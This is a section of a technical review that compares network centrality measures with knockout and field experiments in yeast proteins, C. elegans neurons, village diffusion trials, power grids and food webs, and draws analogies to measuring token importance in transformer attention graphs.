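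## Knockouts and field experiments in real networks

Researchers know the rules of a simulation, but only some of the rules of a yeast cell, a worm's nervous system or a village. To find out what a node does in these real networks, they have to delete a gene, kill a neuron or tell someone a piece of news, and measure what follows. Several groups have compared such measurements with centrality. The best-known correlation, in yeast, seems to be real, but its discoverers' explanation is probably wrong.

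### Lethal gene deletions in yeast

Biologists have deleted the genes of baker's yeast one at a time. If the cell can't live without a gene, they call the gene and its protein essential. *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong, Mason and colleagues, 2001) compared these results with a network of 1,870 yeast proteins and 2,240 physical interactions. About 21% of the proteins with five or fewer links were essential, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. Biologists call this pattern the centrality-lethality rule.

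The 62% is based on only about 0.7% of the proteins, roughly a dozen, that had more than 15 links. Jeong and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.75 between the number of links and the share of proteins with that many links that are essential. Grouping the proteins this way averages out their differences, so the correlation can be high even if degree is a poor predictor of whether any one protein is essential.

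Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, correlated centrality with essentiality across individual proteins in six yeast networks. The Kendall rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.26 for four centralities, including betweenness and eigenvector centrality. Because essentiality is a yes-or-no property, even a perfect ranking would have a coefficient well below 1. Plain degree did better in five of the six networks, where its top-ranked proteins included more essential ones than those of any other measure.

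### Why hubs tend to be essential

Jeong and colleagues suggested that hubs are essential because they hold the network together. When they deleted the most connected proteins in a computer model, the paths between the remaining proteins quickly grew longer. If lost connections killed the cell, betweenness should predict lethality better than degree does. But Zotenko and colleagues found that once they controlled for degree, the correlation between betweenness and essentiality was below 0.05 in every network. Essential proteins also did no more to hold the network together than other proteins with similar degrees. In one network, removing all the essential proteins left 52% of the nodes in the largest connected piece, compared with 50% after removing as many non-essential ones.

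He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed a simpler explanation. A few interactions are themselves essential, and a protein with many interactions is more likely to have one of them. Suppose each interaction is essential with probability $\alpha$, and a protein is essential for some unrelated reason with probability $\beta$. A protein with $k$ interactions is then essential with probability

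$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^k(1-\beta)$$

To estimate $\alpha$, He and Zhang compared a network of 4,126 proteins and 7,356 interactions with randomly rewired versions. The real network had 807 interactions between essential proteins, and the rewired ones had 593 on average. Attributing the whole excess to essential interactions gives an $\alpha$ of about 3%. They estimated $\beta$ at 12.6%. The formula gives a protein with one interaction a 15% probability of being essential, and a protein with ten interactions a 35% probability. It also predicts that 12.6% of proteins with no interactions are essential, and 11.9% of the 1,952 such proteins were.

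In this model, interactions work like lottery tickets, where holding more raises the chance of winning regardless of the holder's position in the network. Similarly, a token's column sum could predict reliance because a token that many positions read is more likely to be read by one that affects the output.

Zotenko and colleagues rejected this model too. It implies that if two proteins don't interact, whether one is essential should be independent of whether the other is, even if they share partners. One network had 1,849 non-interacting pairs with at least three partners in common. The two proteins were both essential or both non-essential in 1,135 of these pairs, while the model predicted about 940.

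Their explanation is that essential proteins cluster in modules, densely connected groups that do a job together, such as assembling the cell's protein-making machinery. If the cell can't live without the job, most of the group's proteins are essential. They also have many links because the group is dense. Among hubs in these vital modules, 76 to 85% were essential, compared with 13 to 35% of other hubs.

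Part of that gap follows from the method, which selects modules because they contain many essential proteins. To account for this, Zotenko and colleagues reassigned the "essential" labels at random, keeping the same distribution of degrees, and repeated the selection. In one network, the random labels gave 67% inside the modules and 43% outside, compared with 80% and 26% for the real labels, so the modules explain a good deal that degree doesn't. Something similar could happen in a transformer if the heads that perform an important task are also strongly connected to one another. Degree would then predict the damage from an ablation even though the number of connections wasn't the cause.

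### Biased data and redundant genes

The correlation may also partly reflect which proteins biologists chose to study. *Towards the identification of essential genes using targeted genome sequencing* found that 42% of the top 5% of yeast proteins by degree were essential, compared with about 17% expected by chance. But it also describes an objection from Coulomb and colleagues that small experiments tend to focus on essential proteins, which therefore accumulate more recorded interactions, and that the correlation disappeared in whole-genome screens. Defenders of the rule reply that those screens are unreliable and incomplete. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, found that a protein's interactions within its own complex or process predicted essentiality better than its total number of interactions, which fits the module explanation.

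The pattern also appears in other species. *Linkers of Cell Polarity and Cell Cycle Regulation in the Fission Yeast Protein Interaction Network* reports that degree was the best network predictor of lethality among 2,770 fission yeast proteins. *Genomic Identification and Functional Characterization of Essential Genes in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that the worm's essential proteins more often have over ten partners. Both papers use interaction data from public databases, so they may share the bias. Attention graphs don't have this problem, because a transformer's weights are available in full.

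Single deletions also miss genes that can replace each other, just as deleting one word at a time can miss both "dull"s in "dull plot, dull acting". *Joint Centrality Distinguishes Optimal Leaders in Noisy Networks* (2014) discusses synthetic lethality, in which yeast survives the loss of either of two genes but dies without both. The paper scores gene pairs in a network of 5,808 genes. It warns that biologists have probably tested well-connected genes more often, so the known lethal pairs may not be typical.

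### Killing single neurons in a worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between them. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan, Vértes and colleagues used this map to predict which neurons the worm needs for movement. They calculated how many of its 95 muscles the worm could control independently in response to a touch, and whether losing a neuron would lower that number, rather than using a standard centrality.

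The calculation is a maximum-flow problem, like attention flow, except that every node and edge has a capacity of one. In one part of the network, signals reach seven muscles through five motor neurons, so the worm can control at most five of the seven independently. Without PDB, one of these neurons, it can control only four. All seven muscles still receive signals, so a test of whether they remain connected would not detect PDB's role.

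Yan and colleagues calculated that removing any one of nine classes of neuron, out of 103, would reduce control of the muscles. Earlier experiments had already linked eight of them to movement, and the ninth, PDB, was a new prediction. They killed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and handled 35 control worms the same way without the laser. Worms normally make most of their deepest turns towards the belly. The control worms made 82% of their deepest turns in that direction, and the worms without PDB made 64%. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018) gives these figures as 86% and 66%.

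The second prediction was that, among six motor neurons that seem to have similar connections, killing DD04, DD05 or DD06 alone would impair movement but killing DD01, DD02 or DD03 alone would not. Yan and colleagues tested four of the six, with 18 to 52 worms for each neuron. Losing DD04 or DD05 changed how the worms moved their tails, while losing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* (Chew, Walker and colleagues, 2017) shows that the team ran the experiments on PDB, DD02 and DD05 twice but those on DD03 and DD04 only once.

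These are impressive predictions, but five neurons are too few to establish how often the method is right. Towlson and colleagues acknowledge that it missed some neurons, such as SMB and RIV, whose removal clearly affects movement. Yan and colleagues didn't compare the method's success rate with that of degree or betweenness. PDB has very few synapses, so ranking neurons by number of connections would probably have missed it but might have found SMB or RIV.

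Towlson and colleagues think the method worked because the question was precise. Earlier attempts to find the neurons that control the whole nervous system gave results that were hard to interpret. The successful predictions came after they specified the touch neurons as inputs and the muscles as outputs. Rollout and attention flow are similarly specific because they connect input tokens to one readout position, but TokenRank doesn't use a readout position.

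### A wiring diagram and measured signals

Researchers can also test the worm's wiring by activating a neuron and recording which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this with light for 23,433 pairs of neurons in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring.

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the worm's wiring and signalling networks for 188 neurons in the head. The correlation between a neuron's number of wired connections and its number of signalling connections was only 0.22. The signalling network had 16 densely interconnected hubs, and only two, AVEL and AVER, were also among the wiring network's densely interconnected hubs.

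Uneven measurement may explain some of the mismatch. A neuron's signalling degree correlated with how often the experimenters observed it (0.71), although Dvali and colleagues found that how often neurons were observed couldn't fully explain which ones were hubs. Their method also tends to miss signals that inhibit other neurons, and they recorded each connection only as present or absent.

The wiring diagram does not show every way neurons influence each other, because they also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a synapse. Randi and colleagues used mutant worms to show that this signalling contributes to the mismatch between wiring and function. The Simons Foundation (2022) reports that wiring and function agree better in the worm's pharynx, its feeding organ, where there is less of this signalling.

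Dvali and colleagues raise another problem that also applies to attention. A neuron with many outgoing connections may be influential because it reaches many others, as eigenvector centrality assumes, or weak because its output is spread thinly among them, as PageRank assumes. In humans, the models that best predict how electrical stimulation spreads through the brain include some dilution.

Hubs in the wiring can still matter as a group. *Connectomics in worms* describes a 2022 experiment in which Uzel and colleagues inhibited several hub neurons at once and disrupted activity across the worm's brain. This is compatible with the low correlation for individual neurons. Similarly, ablating many attention heads together can do damage that ablating any one of them would not.

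### Spreading news and vitamins in villages

In a village, researchers can give information to a few people, called seeds, and measure how far it spreads. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, first asked people in Indian villages who would be good at spreading news. The villagers tended to name people with high diffusion centrality:

$$DC(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j q^t (A^t)_{ij}$$

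Here $A$ records who talks to whom, $q$ is the chance that one person passes the news to another, and $T$ is the number of rounds of conversation. The score is the expected number of times people hear news that starts with person $i$. It is Katz centrality cut off after $T$ steps, and when $T = 1$ it ranks people by degree. The nominees weren't simply the people with the most friends or the most powerful positions.

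Banerjee and colleagues then ran an experiment in 213 other villages. They told a few people in each village, the seeds, about a raffle that anyone could enter with a free phone call, and counted the calls. Villages averaged about 12 calls when the seeds were nominees, 8 when they were random people and 7 when they were respected elders. In a later trial in 521 villages, they gave seeds information about vaccination camps. The number of children vaccinated each month was 22% higher with nominees than with random seeds.

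These are real effects on behaviour, and the centrality measure was designed for the process. But the villagers may also have known who was talkative or trusted, which no network map records. The trials therefore show that nominees are good seeds, though their position may explain only part of that advantage.

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested degree directly in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 people. They introduced vitamins and water-purifying chlorine to 5% of the villagers and let others obtain the products with tickets. For each product, nine villages started with random people, nine with the people who had the most social ties, and nine with friends whom random villagers had named.

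Naming friends works because of the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. Suppose one person in a village of five knows the other four, who don't know one another. The average number of friends is 1.6. If we pick a villager at random and ask for the name of a friend, that friend has 3.4 friends on average.

| First people to receive the vitamins | Tickets redeemed |
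|---|---|
| Friends named by random villagers | 74% |
| Random villagers | 66% |
| Villagers with the most ties | 62% |

Starting with the best-connected people was no better than starting at random for either product, and for vitamins it was worse. This is the clearest failure of degree in a field experiment. One possible reason is that the best-connected people knew many of the same neighbours, as the best individual spreaders often do in simulated epidemics. They may also have been less willing to promote vitamins. But each group had only nine villages, so a few unusual ones could change how the groups rank.

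### Power grids and food webs

For power grids and ecosystems, researchers combine real network data with a model of what happens after a failure, because they can't black out a region or exterminate a species to test a formula. Relying on a model makes this evidence weaker than evidence from a knockout.

In 2010, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the power grid of the eastern United States and in a standard test network. They assessed the damage with two measures that use only the graph, including the increase in path length between nodes, and estimated blackout size with a model of cascading failures. Attacks on chosen nodes did more damage than random failures on every measure, but which attack was worst depended on the measure. Across individual simulations, the graph measures correlated only mildly with blackout size.

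The mismatch makes sense because electricity spreads over all available routes according to the lines' electrical properties, rather than following the shortest path. When one line fails, its load shifts to others and may overload them, and a map of the connections doesn't show how much spare capacity each line has. *A Survey on Centrality Metrics and Their Implications in Network Resilience* (Wan, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers who study attacks on communication networks often choose degree or betweenness because these measures are popular, without showing that they suit the problem.

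PageRank did much better on food webs. In 2009, Allesina and Pascual used a version of it to find the order of extinctions that would make a food web collapse fastest. In their model, a species dies out when it has lost everything it eats. Their version passes importance from each species to its food, so a species is important if important species depend on it. To keep the importance circulating, they added an artificial node that feeds the plants and receives dead matter from every species. This ranking found the best possible order in every web they analysed, but rankings by number of links and by other centralities didn't.

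A small food web shows why. Foxes eat rabbits and mice, which both eat grass. Every species has two feeding links, so degree ranks them all equally. But every other species starves if the grass disappears, whereas none starves if only the rabbits do, because the foxes can still eat mice. If the artificial node passes equal importance to all four species, grass scores 1, rabbits and mice score 0.375 each, and foxes score 0.25. The calculation has the same form as rollout.

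The success is limited because Allesina and Pascual count only the extinctions that are certain under this rule, while a real predator may die out after losing half its prey. The extinctions that PageRank predicted also came from a model whose rule depends on the same links that PageRank uses.

### Comparing the conditions with a transformer

Four conditions help to explain when centrality matched the effects in these systems. The table shows whether each one holds in a transformer.

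| Condition | In other networks | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Edges carry the quantity of interest | Holds for feeding links, fails for the worm's wiring | Fails for attention weights, partly holds for edges that measure effects |
| Effects add up | Fails in yeast modules | Fails for the removal of whole tokens, often holds roughly for small changes |
| Little redundancy | Fails for many yeast genes | Fails in the best-studied circuits, unmeasured for most texts |
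| The process matches the index | Holds for PageRank on food webs, fails for path lengths in power grids | Partly holds for rollout, fails for TokenRank and PageRank |

Attention weights resemble the worm's wiring diagram because both show where a signal can go but not what it does on arrival. The worm's diagram also lacks some routes. An attention graph includes every route between positions, so it mainly lacks the value vectors and feed-forward blocks. Researchers can calculate these exactly for any input, whereas neuroscientists have to measure the worm's signals one pair of neurons at a time.

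*Measuring Social Influence with Networked Synthetic Control* (Chang, 2025) studies a measure of influence that compares a model's predictions of people's behaviour with and without social contact, and attributes the difference to their neighbours. If the model is linear, so that effects add up, a person's influence is exactly $\beta_S S_i$, where $S_i$ is the person's degree and $\beta_S$ is the same for everyone, and degree ranks people's influence perfectly. If social contact interacts with other traits, influence also depends on who the neighbours are, and two people with the same degree can have very different influence. A transformer has many such interactions, since a match score multiplies a query by a key.

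Rollout matches the process better than TokenRank and PR-A do because it follows the layers in order, but it still can't represent contributions that cancel.

Redundancy is the condition with the largest gap in the evidence. Backup heads show that it exists between components, but the tests of rollout, flow and PageRank didn't measure how often one token can stand in for another. A version of the yeast geneticists' double deletion could measure this. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the output after removing token $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the fall after removing tokens $i$ and $j$ together, then

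$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

is zero when the two effects add up. Suppose the output is 1 for the original verdict and 0 otherwise. For the two "dull"s, $I_{ij}$ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which indicates redundancy. For "not good", where the verdict needs both words, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A text of 20 tokens has only 190 pairs, so the test is affordable for short texts. It would help to separate texts in which a centrality score is wrong from those in which single removals are a poor standard for judging it.
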